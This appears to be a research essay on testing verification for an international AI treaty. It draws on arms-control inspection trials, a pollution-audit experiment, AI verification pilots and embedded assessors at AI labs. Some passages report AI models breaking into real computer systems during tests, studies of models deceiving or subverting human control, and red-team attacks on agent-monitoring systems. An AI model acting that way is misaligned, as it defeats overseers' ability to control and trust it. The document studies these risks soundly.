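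*Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between how demanding a treaty's verification is and how many of its signatories fail to ratify it. If anything, signatories were slightly more likely to ratify treaties with more verification. But this result covers only states that had already accepted the terms. Strict inspections may still put states off, because a state that objects to them can refuse to sign or have them removed from the text.

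A better sample would start from proposed agreements, including those never signed. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (Kreps) lists agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where these exist. Researchers could use it to compare the inspection provisions in successful and failed proposals. Even this list would omit treaties that nobody proposed because they seemed hopeless.

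The trade-off suggests that the United States and China would have less reason to refuse inspectors under the MIRI treaty if the inspectors could count chips and measure computation without learning a country's military or commercial secrets. Refusal would be more likely if inspectors needed to see the models themselves.

### Do lasting agreements follow crises?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026) that lasting international regimes rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant led to conventions on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks. They think rapid progress on global AI rules may likewise have to wait for an AI crisis.

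The report supports this with three detailed case studies: the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. Since all three are crises, they can't show how often governments reach agreement without one. They are also mixed evidence that crises lead to international governance. According to the report, WannaCry led to reforms in Britain but very little international governance, and COVID-19 led to little or no international governance that lasted.

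States have also agreed to limits before a crisis. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 restricted weapons in places where states had not yet deployed them, and both are still in force. However, *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives them only 17 and 14 points out of 100 for the strength of their verification, compared with 59 for START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They are therefore weak precedents for the intrusive checks in the MIRI draft.

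A few exceptions do not refute a claim about what happens "more often". Refuting it would require a list of lasting regimes, a definition of a crisis and a time limit, all chosen before anyone checks the dates. The definition matters because crises are common. If relevant crises happen at random about once every five years, 63 percent of agreements will follow one within five years by chance. The claim would fail if the share of lasting regimes that followed a crisis within the time limit were no higher than chance would produce.

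In arms control, the timing does not fit the claim very well. Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although that decade included the September 11 attacks and North Korea's first nuclear test. The collapse of the Soviet Union may have been the crisis behind the 1990s agreements, but if any upheaval counts as a crisis, almost no agreement could contradict the claim.

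*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) offers a different explanation. When a rival's domestic politics become volatile, its enemies grow less certain that it would cheat, so an agreement with strict monitoring becomes worth the risk. In 1987, the Soviet Union had new leadership and Ronald Reagan was in trouble at home over the Iran–Contra scandal. That December, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles. Researchers could compare the two explanations by looking at cases where only a crisis or only political upheaval occurred.

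Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to lead to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all major powers, technical experts already have authority in the field, and institutions are ready to act. Stating these conditions makes the claim easier to test, but they drew them largely from the cases they explain. Chernobyl also fits the conditions badly, because governments adopted two conventions within five months even though most of the harm was in the Soviet Union and several major powers were almost untouched.

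If the crisis-first claim is true, it counts against a forecast that the United States and China will soon adopt the MIRI draft without some alarming event, but not against writing the draft now. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves recommend preparing treaties that governments can adopt quickly. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which American officials had drafted years before other countries were ready to agree. They mention no crisis that persuaded those countries, so Kigali is also some evidence against their main claim.

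Preparation can make sense even if the claim is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have a 5 percent chance of adopting a treaty without a crisis and a 40 percent chance after one, and that the chance of a serious but recoverable crisis is 30 percent. The overall chance of adoption is then 15.5 percent, with more than three-quarters of it coming from the crisis case. If having no draft ready would halve the chance of adoption after a crisis, writing one early adds 6 percentage points to the overall chance. But waiting for a crisis is useless if the first serious one is likely to be an irreversible catastrophe.

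### The objection that AI has no close analogue

Many people object that AI is too different from drugs, aircraft or missiles for their history to count as evidence. Leklem and Maheshwari favour learning from arms control, but they give three reasons for doubt. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997.

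These differences weaken historical predictions of both success and failure. But people who support a mechanism with an analogy can't reject the same analogy when it counts against the mechanism. Suppose a supporter says that an AI inspectorate will work because the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades. An opponent can answer that the agency's inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear complex before 1991 and missed a secret weapons programme. If the supporter replies that chips are not like uranium, the agency's successes no longer support the AI inspectorate either.

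A better reply is for the supporter to name a relevant difference and accept what follows from it. The agency at that time, for example, mostly checked sites that Iraq had declared. If an AI treaty let inspectors go anywhere, Iraq would be a poor guide to it. The supporter would then have to show that governments will grant such access, and the history of arms control is discouraging on that point.

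If a historical analogy doesn't hold, there is one less reason to believe that a mechanism will work, but this doesn't prove that the mechanism will fail. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes past agreements that could serve as models for AI, along with their failures, such as Syria's use of chemical weapons after joining the treaty against them. That one violation refutes only the claim that members never cheat.

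An analogue only has to share the features of AI that matter for one link in the causal chain. Aircraft makers are a reasonable guide to whether an AI company would tell its regulator about a late change to its product, because that probably depends on the company's incentives and on who checks. No past case shares the physical details that determine whether inspectors can find a hidden cluster of chips, so it makes more sense to test that link by creating a new case, as American officials did in 1967 when they asked inspectors to tell real nuclear warheads from fakes.

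## Field trials of treaty inspection

A field trial tests real inspectors and equipment at real sites, usually with a team trying to deceive the inspectors. The American field trial of 1967 is still useful because its organisers knew the right answer to every question they asked the inspectors.

### Field Test FT-34

In the 1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Soviet diplomats argued that this was not disarmament, so in 1965 the Americans proposed to obtain the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons under inspection. But they didn't know whether inspectors could tell that the weapons were real, or how many design secrets the inspectors would learn.

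Field Test FT-34 was the culmination of Project Cloud Gap, which the U.S. government started in 1963 to try out arms control measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The final report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes a test at four working nuclear plants that took about 43 person-years of effort.

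The plants processed 40 real weapons that were due for retirement and 32 fakes, in four identical batches of 18. The 26 inspectors were nearly all serving military officers with some experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry. They trained for ten days, worked in teams of two or four, and had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason to call it fake. The organisers varied how closely the teams could inspect the weapons.

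| Access to the weapons | All calls correct | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | Classified items revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the closed exterior | 48% | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and use better radiation detectors | 75% | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray images | 80% | 95% | 62% | 112 |

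(The report's summary gives 49 and 81 percent for the lowest and highest levels. The classified items include those that inspectors could see elsewhere in the plants.)

Ten of the 18 objects in each batch were real, so an inspector who called every object real would have scored 56 percent. The teams with the lowest access scored lower. They called 15 percent of the real weapons fake but only 3 percent of the fakes, so an object they called fake was more likely than average to be real. The agency concluded that many of these calls were guesses.

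With X-rays, the teams' accusations became much more reliable, since they called 62 percent of the fakes fake and made the same accusation against only 5 percent of the real weapons. But a treaty partner mostly wants to know how far to trust a verdict of "real". The teams still gave that verdict to 38 percent of the fakes, compared with 95 percent of the real weapons, a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. Someone who was 50 percent confident that a weapon was real should have become 71 percent confident after hearing that verdict.

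These figures depend heavily on the fakes. The designers built three of the four kinds to pass inspection up to a certain level of access, and the fourth to pass at every level. They expected the teams to spot none of the fakes from the outside and 75 percent with X-rays. The 3 percent therefore shows that a host can make a fake that looks right from the outside, which is not very surprising. The teams' failure to reach 75 percent with X-rays is more informative.

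The inspectors did even worse in the laboratory. After workers took the weapons apart, the teams used the plants' own equipment to check the purity and composition of the recovered uranium and plutonium. Plant staff secretly falsified 187 of the 504 sample operations, and the inspectors caught seven, or about 4 percent. Most of these detections came from faulty equipment or staff mistakes. The 187 include 12 operations falsified in a later test with three professional scientists, who caught none of them.

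The agency thought that even a 4 percent chance of detection would be a substantial risk for a cheater. At that rate, a host who falsified 100 samples would have a 98 percent chance of being caught at least once if the chances were independent. They weren't, because plant staff corrected their mistakes and their deceptions worked better as the test went on.

Inspectors also compared the weight of each batch with the weight of everything that came out of it. The largest discrepancy was 800 pounds, which was only about 3 percent of the batch but 93 percent of the weight of all the nuclear material recovered from a batch. A small percentage error in the total weight can therefore amount to nearly as much as the nuclear material inspectors are looking for.

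### What the trial refuted

Under the original plan, inspectors were to look briefly at the outside of each weapon, then wait beyond a fence while workers took it apart. The field trial FT-34 refuted the claim that this would let them confirm that the weapons were real. The design was at fault, because the organisers carried out the inspections largely as planned and the inspectors still couldn't tell.

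The trial did not refute verified dismantlement in general. Five teams from the nuclear laboratories later judged the same objects on paper, and they identified every one correctly when given the information that full access to the dismantling would provide. This is only modest evidence that full access would work, since the teams didn't have to collect that information themselves. A panel of weapons experts also rated what a foreign country would learn from full access as about 50 times more valuable than what it would learn from the outside. FT-34 therefore measured the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between catching cheats and exposing secrets.

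The test exposed more secrets than it had to, because nobody had tried to hide classified features. The agency estimated that a purpose-built facility, with standard tools and covers over sensitive parts, would cut the number of classified items exposed from 34 to one at the lowest level of access. With X-rays, the number would fall only from 112 to 59.

The agency recommended such a facility, with little access, if the government wanted to protect its secrets. It recommended complete access if the government wanted to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real. It also said that inspectors should control the laboratory that analyses the samples. It advised that Americans repeat the trial with the actual weapons, buildings and procedures before any treaty inspection, because FT-34 had shown that "all problems cannot be anticipated".

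The agency did not say how much certainty would be enough. The organisers had predicted how many fakes the teams would spot but had not set a pass mark, so a supporter of the proposal could cite the 81 percent and an opponent could cite the 49 percent.

Staff at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted the trial's value from the start. Their main reason, according to the commission's internal memo *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), was that the government had decided it was "immaterial" whether the weapons were real, as long as each side handed over the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium.

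If that is right, the inspectors' failure to spot fake weapons is weak evidence against the proposal. But the proposal then depends on measuring the material correctly, which the inspectors did worst. Their own laboratory would probably have helped a great deal, though FT-34 didn't test this.

### Later trials of warhead inspection

One way to avoid the trade-off is to use a device that measures a weapon but shows inspectors only whether it passed. British and Norwegian scientists built such a device, called an information barrier. It shows a green light if the radiation from a sealed container matches the declared material and a red light if it doesn't, then deletes the data.

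Norway and the United Kingdom held an exercise in June 2009 in which Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb and the United Kingdom sent the inspectors. The bomb was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt. According to their paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the information barrier worked all four times, and the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout. But they could not confirm that the object was the declared kind of weapon. The exercise narrowed the problem because tracking a warhead now looked feasible, although identifying one without seeing its design did not.

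The inspectors' confidence is weak evidence, because the hosts were fully cooperative and the two governments describe no attempt to cheat. The governments noted that both teams were confident despite "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures. For example, some of the seals had started to peel off the painted walls.

Britain hosted a second exercise in December 2010 at one of its nuclear weapons sites. The organisers told the British team to put security first and not to volunteer help. The hosts refused to provide maps and allowed four inspectors at a time into the building, for at most 75 minutes. The Norwegians lost much of that time changing into protective clothing, because the two sides had never agreed on where "the facility" began. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that the Norwegians met their objectives but had little confidence in the results.

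We can't tell from these exercises whether the confident inspectors or the doubtful ones were closer to the truth. A country that wants to cheat can be charming, and an honest one may obstruct inspectors to protect its secrets. The British and Norwegian governments said that some way to measure confidence would be ideal. FT-34 did this simply, by including fakes and counting the mistakes.

Other exercises have mainly revealed practical and human problems. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes an exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the United States and Britain played two fictional nuclear powers that negotiated which equipment to use and then inspected the dismantling of a warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that the players' confidence in the process could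 be "easily disrupted". The chief inspector in NuDiVe, a multinational exercise with simulated nuclear material, told NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, that they ran into unforeseen difficulties, such as managing time, when they tried out the technology.

Rehearsals can also help an inspectorate improve before its first real inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an underground explosion. The treaty is not yet in force, so the organisation preparing for it has held mock inspections. After a large exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008, it revised its equipment, logistics and training, then tested the changes in Jordan in 2014. Such rehearsals are good for finding failures of implementation, but they can't show whether a country would let the inspectors in.

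### How much error governments accept

A trial can measure how often inspectors make mistakes, but governments still have to decide how many mistakes they can accept. They faced this decision in the talks that led to the test-ban treaty of 1963. Seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than scientific calculations.

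Suppose seismometers record 20 suspicious tremors a year in a country, one of them is a secret nuclear test, and inspectors who visit the right site find proof 80 percent of the time. If they choose sites at random, three inspections a year have a 12 percent chance of exposing the test, and seven have a 28 percent chance. Over five years of this, the chance of catching the country at least once is 47 percent with three inspections a year and 81 percent with seven.

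A field trial could replace the invented 80 percent with a measurement. The American government would still have to decide whether to accept a 53 percent chance of missing all five tests. That decision depends on how much five secret tests would help the Soviet Union and how dangerous unlimited testing would be without a treaty.

The two sides had other disagreements, and they never settled on a number of inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

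Daley thinks technical evidence matters because it limits which positions are reasonable. But when the evidence leaves room for doubt, opponents of a treaty can treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the treaty, and supporters can ignore a real weakness. Agreeing on an acceptable error rate before the trial makes both mistakes harder to make.

Joint trials have helped with later agreements. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Two years later, their governments agreed on new verification rules for their 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The joint experiment probably helped, though relations between the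 two countries were also improving quickly.

### What inspectors would have to verify about AI

A treaty like the MIRI draft needs two kinds of inspection. At declared data centres, inspectors have to confirm that each model came from the training run its developer reported, that its test results are genuine, and that the chips were not used for any other large job. Inspectors also have to check that nobody is hiding a data centre or a large collection of chips elsewhere, because even perfect monitoring of declared sites would reveal nothing about secret ones.

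Governments may want to verify more than training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other claims that a verification system might check, including whether a developer ran particular safety tests and how people use a model once it is running.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School at Oxford University, concludes that verifying many such agreements looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, so its conclusion is more persuasive than one based on optimistic assumptions. It is less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. But its conclusion is a judgement about what people could build, and no field trial has yet confirmed it.

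The main disagreement is about secrets, as it was in 1967. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley is more doubtful, because harmless-looking records of how a data centre uses its chips might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, particularly if another country uses AI to combine them with satellite images and hiring data. Better analysis could therefore help spies as well as inspectors. Daley wants inspected countries to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept, but calls it conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

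We could settle part of this disagreement by running a trial with two scores, like FT-34. One team would try to confirm that a data centre had followed the rules, and another would try to learn as many of the centre's secrets as possible from the same records.

### Trials of AI verification

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried out an evaluation in which neither the evaluator nor the developer had to show the other its confidential material. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from seeing the data inside. The developer's model would answer the evaluator's questions inside the enclave, and only the agreed results would come out.

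Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that the organisations took 28 minutes to agree on an evaluation and run it, and that the computing took little more than one of those minutes. The timing matters because slow approvals could make such a system impractical. But nothing in the test was really secret. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the confidential test set was a stand-in with five rows of public data.

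A later pilot used real secrets. In August 2026, AVERI, which evaluates AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the model's internal parameters and Google could not see the questions.

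Both projects were demonstrations, which show that a system can work when everyone involved wants it to. The 2026 pilot is more impressive, because Google is unlikely to have risked a valuable model on a system it distrusted. But neither announcement of the pilot describes anyone trying to break the protection. A demonstration is therefore only a hoop test of security, since a system that a skilled opponent could defeat would usually pass it too.

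Trials of chip monitoring have also begun. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to test recomputation, in which a checker repeats some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes this pilot and a more demanding project, run by the startup Lucid Computing and designed to make the monitoring fail.

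Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial for which Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute that uses the servers for ordinary work. The equipment should confirm where the chips are, what jobs they do and which model they are running. The institute's own red team, a group that plays the attacker, will then try to defeat it. Lucid won't see the red team's plan in advance, and the two sides will agree before testing starts on how to publish the results, including the failures.

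Lucid has also published its pass marks. The equipment must estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10 percent. It must also detect network traffic above an agreed limit and chips moved without permission. Lucid must fix every serious security flaw the testers find.

These targets are better than none, but they could be stricter. Lucid doesn't specify how many unauthorised moves the equipment has to catch, or how many false alarms are acceptable. Even if every flaw the testers found is fixed, a new attack could still defeat the equipment.

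The 10 percent error could also matter more at a larger scale, much like the missing 800 pounds. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 10 percent error that always ran in the same direction would equal the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Random errors would mostly cancel out, and other checks might catch the rest, but a small trial can't settle either point.

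Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its equipment can't detect undeclared computing. If the red team fails to break the equipment, the result will support monitoring at declared sites but not the claim that inspectors could find a hidden cluster. A successful attack will count against this design and others with the same weakness.

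More ambitious trials have only been proposed. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends shared hardware for testing, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. None of the AI trials described here sends inspectors to look for hidden chips, although a treaty would fail if inspectors couldn't find them.

### What an informative trial needs

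The opponents have to be about as capable as the country or company that might cheat. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency admitted that the laboratory deceptions in FT-34 were fairly unsophisticated, so inspectors facing a determined government might have caught even fewer than 4 percent. The opponents also need enough time and money, and a reason to win. If a red team reports that it found no way to cheat, readers should be able to find out who was on it and how long it tried.

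A trial's pass marks have to limit false accusations as well as missed violations. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres, five of which are breaking the rules. If they catch 80 percent of the violators and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the others, they will make four correct accusations and about 50 false ones. A treaty might not survive that many false accusations, even with an 80 percent detection rate. A trial should therefore include many compliant sites, and the inspectors shouldn't know how many there are.

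A field trial also needs a pass mark for speed, because a warning is of little use once someone has trained a dangerous model and copied it. The 60-day limit in the earlier treaty example is one such pass mark.

More attempts also give a more precise estimate of the detection rate. If inspectors find eight of ten hidden clusters, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 44 to 97 percent. If they find 32 of 40, the range is 64 to 91 percent. Forty attempts would cost much more, but the organisers could save money by using existing data centres and moving the same chips between them.

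Whoever runs the trial should commit in advance to publishing its failures. Otherwise, a government could hold five trials and announce only the one that its inspectors passed. But a detailed account of each failure could help real cheats. Daley proposes letting a panel that both sides trust see the details, and publishing the conclusions with their margins of error. The number of successful deceptions can nearly always be public, and FT-34's figures are useful decades later even to readers who don't know how the fakes worked.

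## Pilot programmes and field experiments on audits

Unlike the officers who inspected warheads in 1967, commercial auditors often have a reason to please those they inspect, because the audited company chooses them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. Financial audits and New York's hiring audits both work this way. In 2009, researchers began a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether auditors would report more honestly under different rules.

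### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits of plants that are likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed these audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

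The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
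- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions.

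| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that backchecks found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for dust, but the backchecks found that 59 percent did.

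We can turn these results into likelihood ratios if we assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. Under the old system, auditors passed about 65 percent of the readings that were really over the limit, so a pass was about 1.5 times as likely for a clean reading as for a dirty one. Under the new system they passed about 14 percent, so the ratio was about 7. A regulator who was 50 percent confident that a reading was within the limit should have become 61 percent confident after a pass under the old system and 88 percent confident after a pass under the new one.

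Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey took 2,953 samples at 408 plants, and average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The estimate is somewhat fragile, falling to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern arose because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

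The regulator did punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of them. This probably mattered a good deal, because honest audits might not have reduced pollution if nobody acted on the reports. Plants were no more likely to submit an audit under the new system, and about 30 percent in each group failed to do so.

### Which part of the reform worked

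The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary safeguards keep auditors honest when the audited firm chooses and pays them. Auditors there already needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Someone who proposes AI audits with similar safeguards should explain why they would work better for AI.

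But the experiment doesn't show that payment by the client caused the false reports. The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the improvement could have come mainly from random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee or the backchecks. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, too few plants per group to measure the effects reliably.

Testing one part at a time could also have been misleading. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. A plant could get around a central fund by bribing the auditor, unless someone checks the readings. Backchecks alone might do little if plants can still choose an auditor known to be lenient. A government that tried only the central fund might therefore see it fail and wrongly conclude that paying auditors independently is useless, even though the full package works.

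The accuracy bonus started a year later than the rest of the new system, so there is some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, as we would expect if the bonus made auditors more honest. However, the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

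An AI auditor who wants to be hired again has much the same incentive as the auditors in Gujarat, but the auditor's work is harder to check. An engineer can go back to a chimney and measure the dust, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. A second team could catch false reporting by repeating an AI auditor's tests, but if the tests themselves miss the problem, the second team will reach the same wrong conclusion.

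### Outside assessors at Anthropic

The access that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 has begun, in rather different forms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, could work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports the details in Ukrainian. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

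Anthropic chose METR, so the arrangement lacks the random assignment used in Gujarat. But METR depends on Anthropic much less than a Gujarat auditor depended on a plant. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026. AI companies provide METR with access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. If METR annoyed Anthropic, it would mainly risk losing access, which may be as valuable to an evaluator as a fee.

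METR's earlier work gives some idea of how useful such access is. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They had only the company's internal report to work from. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

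Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review but asked for no redactions. An unused veto is only weak evidence of independence, since reviewers can soften a report to avoid a veto. The reviewers' published criticism is better evidence, because an auditor who mainly wanted to please the company would probably have left it out.

METR had much more information for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. According to METR's companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, the company removed most of the evidence METR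 had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement.

Preparing material for outsiders can also reveal problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and found three. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff assembling material for METR found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. This is only one example, but it supports the claim that companies search more carefully when they expect outsiders to check.

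### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose them, and each has a defined task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce have published more of their terms.

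| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether models subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| What OpenAI can remove from reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, on request |
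| Other limits on publication | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the rules about redactions and employees.

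*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It expects to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, on terms the two haven't settled, so it has some reason to maintain a good relationship with OpenAI even without a fee.

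Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that this falls well short of what Altman promised. The researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

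A list of approved employees is a weakness if the aim is to learn what the company would prefer to hide. It matters less for questions that assessors can answer by running tests. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the internal systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic, and a METR employee and a colleague from another organisation later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. This shows that outsiders can find faults quickly, though we don't know how many they missed.

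### What would show that the arrangement fails

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, so talk of auditing them is premature. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims, and its pilot at OpenAI uses four. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would refute. Another is that "strong" evaluations do not elicit subversion. This is harder to refute, because OpenAI could reply that any evaluation that elicited it was unfair. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on which evaluations count.

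Those claims concern the models. The claim that embedded assessors make a company safer needs failure conditions of its own, such as these:

| Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Assessors miss most of the faults that a third party plants in test models, or find no more than the company's own staff do | The assessors' ability to detect problems |
| A second team, chosen by lot, repeats a fifth of the tests and regularly gets worse results for the company | The assessors' honesty or care |
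| Test scores cluster just below the level that would require stricter safeguards | The company's reporting, as in Gujarat |
| The company knew of a serious incident within the assessors' task and didn't tell them | The access |
| The company ignores serious findings, or replaces assessors soon after they publish criticism | The effect on the company's behaviour |

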